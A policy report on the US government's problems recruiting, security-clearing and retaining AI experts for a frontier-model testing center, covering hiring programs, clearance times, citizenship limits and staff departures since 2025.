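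Kupor said in November that the program was "going really well," and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal. Kupor had blamed the slow start on the government's "heavyweight" hiring process and on confusion in agency personnel offices about which rules applied. Eric Sidle, the housing department's chief information officer, also defended OPM, saying that agencies' personnel staff were busy with other priorities. Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, called the candidates "likely the strongest pool of technical talent ever assembled in government." Corcos had seen the candidates, but he was not a neutral judge because he was recruiting from the pool.

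Critics of the program mostly object to the administration's earlier staff cuts. Almost 20,000 technology workers left the government during those cuts in 2025. Max Stier, the president of the Partnership for Public Service, said that some of the new effort was "duplicating stuff that used to exist that no longer does." Former federal technologists were also skeptical about the program's ties to industry and its preference for beginners. Newhouse (2026) noted in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the Biden administration had used the same methods, such as job postings shared by several agencies.

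The Recoding America Fund, a philanthropic initiative to make government work better, welcomed another attempt to bring in technical talent. This is compatible with Stier's view, since a program can be worth having even if it replaces something the same administration closed.

The Tech Force probably has few frontier AI experts, though no count exists. *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), a June memo to agency heads, listed 431 software engineers, 209 data analysts and 271 project managers available through the program. All 911 were in the IT specialist job category, and none of the groups was for AI research or model testing. The Institute for Law & AI found that the program focused more on modernizing old computer systems than on the kind of evaluation the federal testing center does. The institute suggested adding evaluation to the program, partly because a chance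 to do national security testing might attract stronger applicants.

Some Tech Force engineers could still help a regulator run its tests and could learn much of what they lack from experienced evaluators. The program has shown that several hundred such engineers will take a two-year federal job at grade 14 pay, but not that the evaluators who would train them will too.

### The Pentagon's War Force

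By the end of June 2026, OPM and the Defense Department had started War Force, a branch of the Tech Force that sought hundreds of "forward deployed" software engineers. The software industry uses this term for engineers who work directly with a system's users and adapt the system to their needs. The jobs were at grade 14, with salaries starting at $125,776, and lasted no more than two years, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon launches 'War Force' campaign in push for software engineers*.

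Applications closed on July 17, and the Pentagon expected to interview candidates from late July into August. The recruits were to support the department's AI strategy and its large internal technology projects. Neither the Pentagon nor OPM appears to have published a separate count of the people hired.

The Pentagon wanted people with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems, according to *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026). That description could cover frontier AI experts, but it fits far more people who build software around models that others trained. Nothing published shows how many of each applied.

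### How long federal hiring takes

The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal year 2024, the latest year with an official figure, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*. OPM wants to cut this to 80 days in fiscal 2026. Earlier efforts to speed up hiring had not worked, and the average in fiscal 2023 was one day longer than in 2022 and four days longer than in 2021, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*.

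The Federation of American Scientists divided the 101 days into two stages. On average, it takes 55 days from a manager's request to hire someone until a candidate accepts an offer, and another 46 until the new employee starts. Direct hire and excepted-service appointments mainly shorten the first stage.

These averages cover every kind of federal job, and OPM's goals include no separate figure for AI experts. The Tech Force is a useful comparison because it had a simpler type of appointment and strong political support. Applications opened on December 15, 2025, and the first recruits started about five months later, in May 2026. Some of that time went into building a new screening system, so later groups should be faster. But Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained in June that it still took a long time to bring recruits on board after OPM had found them.

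Even 80 days may be too long for a candidate with an offer from an AI company. None of the drives published figures on how many people withdrew while waiting, so the number of good candidates lost to delay is unknown.

### Why many applications led to few hires

A low ratio of hires to applications is normal in the federal government. It typically receives more than 22 million applications a year and hires about 350,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*.

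| | Applications | Hires | Applications per hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government, typical year | 22 million | 350,000 | 63 |
| Digital Service, during the talent surge | 3,109 | 23 | 135 |
| Tech Force, to November 2026 | 35,000 (expressions of interest) | about 500 at work | 70 |

Part of the gap between applications and hires comes from weak applications and from the strict screening a selective employer would want. But the Digital Service counted 507 applicants with AI or AI-enabling expertise and had hired only one person into such a role by the end of March 2024, with about eight more due to start by May. Those hires amount to fewer than 2% of the applicants. More than that were probably good enough, but the Digital Service had few places to fill.

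Job fairs ran into a similar limit. One in October 2024 had more than 2,000 registered participants and a waiting list of about 3,400, but agencies can hire only as many people as they have approved jobs and money for. The application numbers that hiring drives publicize are therefore a much better measure of interest in federal work than of how many people agencies could hire.

In January, Kupor said of the Tech Force that he wasn't worried about demand from agencies and that "our big challenge is supply." By June, OPM had 3,529 vetted candidates across all its shared lists, including those for jobs outside technology, and he was urging agencies to hire them. His memo asked agencies to clear up delays caused by missing interview panels, unconfirmed funding, questions about job categories, security checks and too little capacity to onboard people. By then, at least for general technical jobs,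 the main obstacle was agencies' ability to hire rather than the supply of candidates.

Splitting the work between OPM and the agencies makes this worse. An agency that has neither budgeted for a recruit nor taken part in the screening has less reason to act quickly. The Institute for Law & AI pointed to the Presidential Management Fellows, an older program for early-career staff in many fields, in which OPM also chose finalists and left the hiring to agencies. Over the ten years before the program ended in 2025, on average, half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some finalists probably took other jobs while they waited.

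Preference rules can also keep managers from hiring the person they want. Kupor and his adviser Noah Peters explained in Statecraft's *Merit vs. Tenure* that in ordinary competitive hiring, veterans get 5 or 10 extra points on a 100-point scale, and some disabled veterans go to the top of the list. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval program for cloud software, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency then temporarily put him on leave. Laid-off federal workers also get priority for many vacancies, but Kupor said that rule does not apply to the Tech Force.

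A regulator could avoid some of these problems by recruiting for itself, as the Digital Service did. It would know which skills it needed, its own experts could judge the candidates, and the office making the offer would already have money for the salary. It would also fill dozens of specialist posts instead of a thousand general ones, so it could approach likely candidates directly. A large pool of vetted software engineers would help it much less, except in filling the engineering jobs that support the experts.

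## Security clearances and the citizenship requirement

A regulator that recruits its own staff has to get them through federal vetting, which usually takes longest for jobs that require a security clearance. In early 2026, the fastest 90% of Top Secret vetting cases took about five months on average. But most testing of frontier models doesn't require classified information, so the wait would probably delay only some of a regulator's staff. The citizenship rule could exclude more people, because it applies to every employee at the testing center.

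### How an agency grants a clearance

A clearance is an official decision that the government can trust someone with classified information up to a certain level. The main levels are Secret, for information that could seriously damage national security if it got out, and Top Secret, for information that could do exceptionally grave damage. Some intelligence is also classed as sensitive compartmented information, which requires separate approval. Even people with the right clearance may see only what they need for their work.

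An agency or one of its contractors has to sponsor a candidate for a clearance, usually after making a conditional job offer. The candidate then completes a long questionnaire about relatives, past jobs, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, and debts. In most cases, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, checks the answers against official records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. An adjudicator then weighs the findings against government-wide guidelines and makes the decision. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test and a psychological or medical exam, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

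Staff with clearances can handle classified material only in approved rooms and on approved computers, both of which are expensive to build. Small contractors and universities can avoid some of the cost by using a service provider's classified systems, according to a March meeting report from NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on contractor security. A regulator could borrow another agency's rooms, though running a frontier model there would also take a lot of secure computing power.

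### How long clearances take

Clearances slowed after 2024 and then sped up. The full process for a Top Secret-level case took an average of 183 days in the summer of 2024, 220 a year later and 148 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform. Secret-level cases went from 96 days to a peak of 122 in early 2025, then down to 85. The government's targets are 75 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret.

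All these averages leave out the slowest 10% of cases, a convention that Congress established in 2004. The council now counts every case, but so far only for the investigation stage. Between April and June 2026, the average Top Secret-level investigation took 67 days under the old method and 82 under the new one. If both figures are right, the slowest tenth averaged about 217 days, or seven months, for the investigation alone.

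Contractors' employees wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported their average times in September 2026, counting all cases. For Top Secret clearances, adjudication took 126 days, more than half of the total wait, and the investigation took 97.

| Full process | Cases counted | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, early 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
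| Contractors, September 2026 | All | 197 days | 243 days |
| Intelligence agencies | Overall average, level not specified | – | 9 to 12 months |

An AI researcher joining a civilian agency may not fit any of these groups. The government-wide average includes a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) pointed out. It seems reasonable to expect a Top Secret clearance to take five to eight months, with a real chance that it will take much longer.

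Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). Small quarterly changes in the figures therefore mean little, though the fall since 2025 is probably too large to be an error.

The backlog of investigations also fell from a high of 725,000 cases in April 2018 to slightly more than 290,000 by September 2024 and about 100,000 by January 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's identity crisis* (2026). It has since grown. The Performance Accountability Council's main report put it at 121,000 for the spring quarter, while the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* put it at more than 152,000. Part of the growth came from follow-up inquiries into people the government had already vetted. The council warned that the larger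 backlog could slow new investigations.

These delays can hold up a whole agency's recruitment. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was trying to rebuild after staff cuts when its acting director said about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The Performance Accountability Council acknowledged that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting process, but did not say how many.

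### Why AI researchers may wait longer

AI is an unusually international field, and foreign ties are one of the main things investigators look into. Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Many of those who have become citizens still have parents or siblings abroad. A relative in China usually raises more questions than one in Canada, because investigators consider whether a foreign government could use the relationship to pressure the employee.

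Professional contacts can add to the work of getting a clearance. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% earned their undergraduate degrees in China, so an American with a long publication record may well have Chinese co-authors. A single joint paper is unlikely to matter much, but a close, continuing collaboration could. The questionnaire also covers foreign business interests and conferences abroad, and a founder whose startup took foreign money may have to explain the investors. There appear to be no published figures on how often any of this delays an AI researcher's clearance.

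Past drug use is another common problem. The Institute for Law & AI heard from experts that some agencies tolerate almost none, while others disregard use from several years ago. Most states have legalized marijuana in some form, but using it can still count against a candidate for a federal clearance. Agencies sometimes waive the rules for someone they badly need, but waivers are inconsistent and take time. The institute thought the rules could especially deter people from Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

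Someone who has a clearance can also face delays when changing agencies. In principle, agencies accept each other's clearances, but the institute heard that employees may wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept theirs. Within the Pentagon, a transfer takes no more than about two days. GAO had earlier found no reliable data on how often agencies accept one another's clearances, so it is hard to tell how common the long waits are.

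### Which of a regulator's jobs would need a clearance

Whether a job needs a clearance depends on the information it involves, and a model's dangerous ability is not in itself classified. AI companies' employees, many of them foreign nationals, test unreleased models without clearances. The testing center's recruitment page lists no clearance requirement for any of its six teams.

| Task | Clearance needed? |
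|---|---|
| Reading companies' safety reports and writing rules | Rarely |
| Testing general abilities, jailbreaks and agent hijacking | Rarely |
| Testing hacking skills | Only with classified targets or techniques |
| Testing help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Often, if the test draws on weapons secrets |
| Studying foreign models | Only when using intelligence, not for public models |
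| Inspecting a company's security | Only when using intelligence about specific threats |

Biologists can use published science to test whether a model gives sound laboratory advice, but they would need a clearance to compare its answers with what the government knows about actual weapons programs. A regulator could leave most of this classified work to the Energy Department and other agencies whose staff already have clearances, as the Institute for Progress assumed in its estimate for the testing center.

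That estimate included about 119 technical staff for a well-funded center. If a third of them needed clearances, which is only a guess, about 40 would have to wait and the other 80 could start without a clearance. That second group would still need ordinary vetting, but about 80% of new federal workers start before it is finished, according to the council's supplemental figures. They start after a "preliminary determination," a quick check of forms, fingerprints and the most useful records. The 80% figure is uncertain because only about half of agencies supplied data. In the spring of 2026, the check took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones.

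However, more of the work could become secret. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the White House process for agreeing safety measures with AI companies was already largely confidential by August. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, describes a Reuters report that the National Security Agency (NSA) is considering requiring clearances for AI companies' code-breaking research, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. If the government treated other powerful AI abilities the same way, a regulator might need clearances for most of its testers.

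### How far the citizenship rule shrinks the pool

The testing center hires only US citizens, according to NIST. A non-citizen therefore can't work there even in a job that involves no secrets. Non-citizens are also ineligible for clearances, although agencies can sometimes give them limited access to classified information.

No current survey shows what share of AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. The 70% figure is too high because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. The share among new PhDs is a better guide. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) puts non-citizens at nearly half of graduates from AI-related doctoral programs, while Lawfare, a national security law publication, put them at more than half.

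Some foreign PhD graduates leave the country. Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) cites research that at least 65% of foreign science and engineering PhDs in each graduating class since 2000 have stayed. Among foreign computer science PhDs who graduated in 2017, 87% intended to stay. If half of a class of 100 were non-citizens and all the citizens stayed, about 33 to 44 non-citizens would remain alongside 50 citizens, making up 40% to 47% of the remaining graduates. Some later become citizens, which lowers the share, but researchers who trained abroad also arrive, which raises it. The citizenship requirement therefore probably excludes between a third and a half of the researchers a regulator might want.

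A loss of that size would make recruitment harder but not impossible. Suppose AI companies employed 600 people with the right skills and a regulator needed 60. It would have to attract one in ten of them, or one in six of the citizens if 40% were not citizens. The citizenship requirement would matter less for conventional security specialists, who are more likely to be citizens.

Researchers can take many years to naturalize, and some will leave first, so waiting for them to become citizens won't solve the problem quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that China's AI industry is now more attractive to Chinese researchers abroad because its companies and universities also train frontier models.

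Competition for citizens would increase if the government also restricted foreign staff at AI companies. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Just Security warned that the same could happen with future models. Companies that expected new controls would have more reason to keep the American researchers a regulator hoped to hire.

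Congress could let a regulator hire some non-citizens for unclassified work. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a similar approach for AI companies, in which vetting depends on what an employee can access. Most employees would need only basic screening, while those able to copy a model's weights would face the closest checks. Export law might still bar Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests, but not from working with models in general.

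### The case for careful vetting

Foreign intelligence services have good reason to try to place or recruit someone at a frontier AI regulator. A copy of a model's weights could save a rival government years of research, and details of how a company trains its models might be nearly as useful. AI companies take the threat seriously. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Companies are paying former intelligence officers as much as $500,000. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, and the head of the intelligence firm Strider said that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

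Insiders are especially hard to stop because they need access to do their jobs. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter limits on what AI company employees can access. A regulator could be a better target than any single company. Its testers might handle unreleased models from several competitors, some with their safeguards removed, and know about weaknesses that the companies had not yet fixed. That would justify closely vetting even staff who never see classified documents.

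This is a good argument for thorough investigations, which will reasonably take longer for some candidates with complicated foreign ties. It does less to justify leaving files in a queue, since a fourth month of waiting for an adjudicator adds no security if nobody is reviewing the case.

### Ways to shorten the wait

An interim clearance lets someone start on classified work after an initial review, while the full investigation continues. The Institute for Law & AI reported that this can save several months. However, some agencies rarely grant interim clearances, and others restrict holders so much that they can do little useful work. A candidate with close relatives abroad may also be denied an interim clearance, because the initial review must raise no concerns.

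Since 2018, the government has been trying to speed up the whole system through a reform program called Trusted Workforce 2.0. The program is reducing five levels of investigation to three and has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations with continuous checks of official records. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to carry out investigations under the new standards, and the rest are due to follow by the end of September 2027. The vetting agency is also using AI to make what one official called "little tiny decisions" before passing cases to a human, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

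The council rated its own progress on speed as "fair" and on managing risk as "poor." GAO found in early 2025 that agencies had only partly carried out most of the reforms, and the government has still not fully deployed the computer system the reforms depend on. Faster investigations also do not shorten the wait for adjudication. By the spring of 2026, 39 of a planned 68 agencies used software to decide simple cases automatically, but cases involving AI researchers with foreign relatives and co-authors will often be more complicated.

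A regulator could get more from priority treatment. The vetting agency carried out about 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal year 2025, so moving 60 AI experts to the front of the queue would hardly delay anyone else. A new Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency a little over $5,000, and more with priority processing. Even at twice that price, clearing all 60 would cost about $600,000, far less than their salaries. Paying for priority could shorten the time a file spends waiting, though it would not remove questions about foreign ties.

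Agencies can also clear experts before they need them, while those experts keep their outside jobs, as the proposed National AI Reserve Corps would do. This suits a crisis team better than a permanent regulator, whose staff would mostly go through clearance once. But a new regulator would probably have some months between the passage of its law and its first deadlines, and could start clearing its earliest recruits then.

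The most useful step would be to require clearances only for jobs that need them. A new engineer could start on jailbreak tests within weeks and get a clearance later if they needed to move to classified work. But staff without clearances could not see some of the evidence behind the regulator's decisions, so managers would have to plan projects around each person's access. For a team of a few dozen testers, that would be a smaller problem than leaving most of the posts empty for half a year.

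## Layoffs, dismissals and resignations since 2025

Almost 20,000 technology workers left the federal government in 2025, but the administration laid off about half of the departing IT staff or paid them to leave, so the total is limited evidence that a regulator couldn't keep its experts. In 2026 the administration also turned away its own first choice to lead the testing center. There is much less evidence that AI companies lured federal experts away, though official records rarely give a person's reason for leaving.

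### The 2025 cuts at NIST

Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the testing center (then called the AI Safety Institute), left in early February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). President Trump had taken office about two weeks earlier, and his plans for the institute were unclear. Leaders appointed under one president often leave under the next, so Kelly's departure is weak evidence about how pay affects retention.

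On February 19, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to fire up to about 500 probationary employees. Officials had not settled the final number, and the institute's staff "could" be among those fired. Axios' *Scoop* on the same plan put the number at 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff running the government's semiconductor programs, and described the institute as "gutted."

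In March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the semiconductor offices and none of them technical staff, Axios confirmed. That was about 15% of the number in the February reports. The institute's engineers and researchers therefore seem to have kept their jobs, even though almost all were on probation.

Some commentators had already accepted the larger number as fact. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, wrote of "firing hundreds of AI experts," although many of the threatened jobs were in semiconductor programs and the firings never reached that scale. He had better grounds for warning that experts would have second thoughts about government work after seeing how little job security it offered.

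Over the whole year, NIST lost many more people than it fired. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that more than 700 people left and the agency shrank by about 17%. Only about 80 took the government's deferred resignation offer, which kept employees on full pay for months if they agreed to leave. NIST completed no formal layoffs. If all 73 dismissals stood, roughly 550 people resigned, retired or left for other reasons, such as the end of a fixed-term job. Some would have left anyway, but there was also a hiring freeze, and in October the Energy, Commerce and Health departments sent about 1,300 layoff notices, which a court and then Congress blocked.

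NIST's Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory validates the encryption products that federal agencies buy, and the 30 most recent validations had taken an average of 348 days each. David Hawes, who manages this work, said his office had reduced its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months "in spite of the loss." Leaders of the laboratory's computer security division also left in 2025, along with about ten of their staff, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

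There seems to be no public count of departures from the testing center itself. The center had slightly more than 20 staff in 2025 and perhaps 30 by July 2026, when Transformer reported that the 100-person British institute was more than three times as large. These rough figures don't suggest a collapse in staffing. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment, was still the center's head of AI safety, though he could presumably earn many times his federal salary at an AI company.

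### Why probation is risky for a new team

Firing probationary staff affects new teams most because probation depends on how recently people joined, not on their skills. An office of 1,000 people that replaces 8% of its staff each year and has a one-year probation would have about 80 people on probation at any time. If the office fired all of them, the other 920 could share the work and train replacements, but the same policy would leave nobody on a testing team of 25 that had hired everyone in the past year.

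Agencies had done much of their AI hiring shortly before the firings. About a quarter of federal job listings that specified AI skills dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Many of the people hired for those jobs were still on probation in February 2025.

The cybersecurity agency CISA also dismissed a recruit with 12 years of government service, two master's degrees and a recent doctorate. The recruit was one of 142 people the agency had hired through a special program for cybersecurity talent, CBS News reported. CISA did not disclose how many others from the program it fired.

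OPM had directed agencies to fire their probationary employees, even competent ones, with some exceptions. Agencies could keep the highest performers in "mission critical" roles and anyone covered by an OPM-approved exemption, according to the U.S. District Court's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). NIST may have used one of these exceptions for its technical staff.

Two federal courts ordered about 20 agencies to take dismissed employees back, but higher courts suspended both orders. One case ended after an appeals court found that the states that brought it had no standing to sue. In the other, Judge William Alsup ruled in September 2025 that OPM had broken the law because it had no authority to tell other agencies to fire their staff. Government Executive (2025) put the number of firings at roughly 25,000. Alsup did not order agencies to rehire everyone, and the government's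 appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026).

Many of the 25,000 probably got their jobs back, since GAO counted only about 6,700 employees who left 22 major agencies through probationary dismissal in 2025. Zhang found that agencies fired and reinstated some people more than once, and that others did not return to work until December. The chance of reinstatement is poor protection for an engineer choosing an employer, because someone able to test frontier models would probably have taken another job long before the September ruling.

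### The talent surge, the AI Corps and the Digital Service

The Biden administration's AI talent surge had brought in about 250 people by late 2024, many of them still on probation or in fixed-term jobs when President Trump took office. His administration soon pushed most of them out, according to former officials in Bennett's April 2025 TIME report, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*. Angelica Quirarte, who helped recruit the group, estimated that about 10% were still in government.

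Quirarte's estimate implies that about nine in ten of these people left in the administration's first three months. Ordinary turnover can't explain a loss on that scale. Even at a normal turnover rate of 30% a year, fewer than one in ten would have left in that time. But her estimate is not a count, and she had left the government herself in February, so the number who stayed could be a good deal higher.

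Quirarte had worked for different administrations in California and had intended to stay under the new president, but she resigned after 23 days. She told TIME that "it was not an environment where you assumed good intent" and that people were "operating out of fear." Most of the people she had recruited were not frontier AI experts, but a new regulator would probably use the same kinds of appointment, which would make its staff just as easy to remove.

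The U.S. Digital Service, by then renamed the U.S. DOGE Service, had become the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In February 2025 the service laid off about 40 employees, and a round of resignations followed. Those laid off were mostly designers, product managers, and personnel and contracting staff. Only one was an engineer, according to *Federal technology staffers resign rather than help Musk and DOGE*, an Associated Press report published by WHYY. The engineer, Jonathan Kamens, believed he had lost his job for publicly endorsing Kamala Harris and for criticizing Musk to colleagues.

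Later that month, 21 of the remaining 65 or so employees resigned together, including engineers and data scientists. All had held senior jobs at technology companies such as Google and Amazon, so many had presumably accepted lower pay to join the government. In their resignation letter, they refused to "compromise core government systems" or "dismantle critical public services," and complained that visitors who would not give their names had questioned them about their political loyalty. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, replied that protests would not deter the president.

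The service lost about 60 of its roughly 105 people in a month. The administration chose to make the layoffs, but the resignations were a failure to retain staff, because Musk had tried to keep the engineers. Higher pay would not have addressed the objections in their letter.

The administration also closed 18F, a technology office at the General Services Administration (GSA) that helped other agencies build online services. Over the year, 5,180 people left GSA, equal to 47% of its average workforce, and it hired 232, according to GAO.

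According to Werner, the Department of Homeland Security had effectively disbanded its AI Corps as a central unit by early 2026, and many members seem to have moved to other technical teams. The evidence is thin, since Werner cites unnamed reports. If the reports are right, the department still has many of these experts but no longer has a central team to recruit more.

### The departures of Collin Burns and Chris Fall

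Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was director of the testing center for four days in April 2026, according to Transformer. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. It had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security."

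The Commerce Department gave a different account, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said Burns was still being onboarded when it decided to "move in a different direction" and chose Chris Fall.

These accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job and who decided to drop him. In both, a frontier AI expert was willing to work for the government despite low pay and slow hiring, and the administration changed its mind. The White House was hostile to one company, so the episode may worry researchers from Google or OpenAI less. But nobody can be sure which company will be out of favor in two years, and employees who give up unvested stock for a federal job won't get the stock back if the government drops them.

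Fall had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. When the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on July 20, an official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios. When the department announced the appointment in April, it called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a time limit in its statement to Mitchell.

If Fall was only a caretaker, his exit doesn't show that the center can't keep its leaders. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, suspected that the White House had forced Fall out too. There is no sign that a company outbid the government for him. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

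### Unpublished reports and closer ties to the White House

In June 2026 the administration told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. The order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers.

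Members of both parties objected to a general halt. In a June letter, Senator Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and he praised the center's public comparisons of Chinese and American models. In August, Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department on behalf of the Democrats on the House committee on competition with China, asking why the center had stopped publishing on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which the administration had told it to study in the AI Action Plan (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

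The halt was partial at first. In July, the center and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. By November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

A long halt in publishing could make the jobs less attractive. Researchers build their reputations largely through published work, and those who plan to return to a university or a company after a few years need publications from that time. An intelligence agency can recruit people who accept secrecy from the start, but many of the center's staff joined a research unit that published its results. There is no public evidence so far that anyone has left for this reason.

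Other agencies would also need enough staff to take on the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported that CISA had lost a third of its workforce and nearly all of its senior career officials.

The White House became more involved in running the center. Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to manage it jointly with him, Reuters reported, citing The Information. The three senior officials due to move to the White House in the autumn would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

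Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. That argument has some merit, because the center had little influence on the June decisions about Anthropic's models, and some experts would rather work where officials act on their results. But its budget had not grown by November, and losing three senior people from a staff of perhaps 30 would leave a large gap. Any influence it gained would also last only as long as the president's advisers wanted its advice.

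None of the center's teams was hiring by the end of September, according to NIST, probably for lack of money. The government-wide hiring freeze may have contributed, though it allows exceptions for national security. Without new hires, a team of 25 that loses 15% of its members each year would have 18 left after two years.

### How much of the loss came from the market

Government-wide figures also suggest that policy caused more departures than competition from private employers did. MeriTalk reported that more than 17,000 IT management and telecommunications staff left in 2025, including 435 who were laid off and 8,910 who took deferred resignation. Just over half therefore left through measures meant to shrink the workforce. Adding computer scientists, computer engineers and data scientists brings the total to 19,519, according to Nextgov's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last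 year* (2026).

Deferred resignation makes it harder to separate the effect of political decisions on departures from the effect of the job market. The administration chose to make the offer, but it was worth most to employees who could easily find another job, such as technologists with good private offers. The program may therefore have encouraged the hardest-to-replace employees to leave.

More than 10,000 federal employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left their jobs in 2025, or 14% of that group, according to The Daily Beast's summary of an analysis by the journal Science. At 14 research agencies, 11 left for every one who joined, and each agency lost far more of these employees than in 2024. Federal policy almost certainly caused most of the increase, because private pay for biologists and physicists did not jump in a single year.

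These scientists do not seem to have left at a higher rate than other federal workers. Total departures from the 22 agencies in GAO's data equaled 17.6% of their workforce, though the comparison is rough because that figure includes temporary staff. If private employers had been the main cause of the departures, the people with the most marketable skills should have left faster than everyone else.

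OPM's director, Scott Kupor, stressed that most departures were voluntary. He expected about 317,000 for the year, of which 24,000 would be involuntary and 129,000 routine attrition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). By his figures, about 60% of departures would not be routine. Voluntary departures also range from an engineer leaving for a better-paid job to the Digital Service staff resigning in protest.

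Little research has followed federal AI experts after they leave. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* looked at 27 people who had overseen the use of AI at federal agencies. For most of them, the job reinforced the career they already had, which gives little support to the idea that government service is mainly a route into a different, better-paid career. But the group was small, and chief AI officers do very different work from people who test frontier models.

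Some evidence supports the market explanation. Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in the first Trump White House, has complained that much higher wages draw many experts to private companies, according to Frazier. Higher pay may explain some of the roughly 550 other departures from NIST and some of those from the testing center. Private demand also makes politically driven staff losses hard to reverse. As Axios noted during the NIST firings, dismissed technical staff may not want to come back when they can easily find work elsewhere.

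Showing that the government can't keep frontier AI experts would require cases in which they left secure, useful government work for more money. There have been hardly any clear cases since 2025, partly because the government so rarely offered such work. The talent-surge dismissals and the treatment of Burns show only that the administration chose not to keep people it could have kept. The Digital Service resignations are better evidence of a retention problem, but that problem depends on what the government asks its experts to do.

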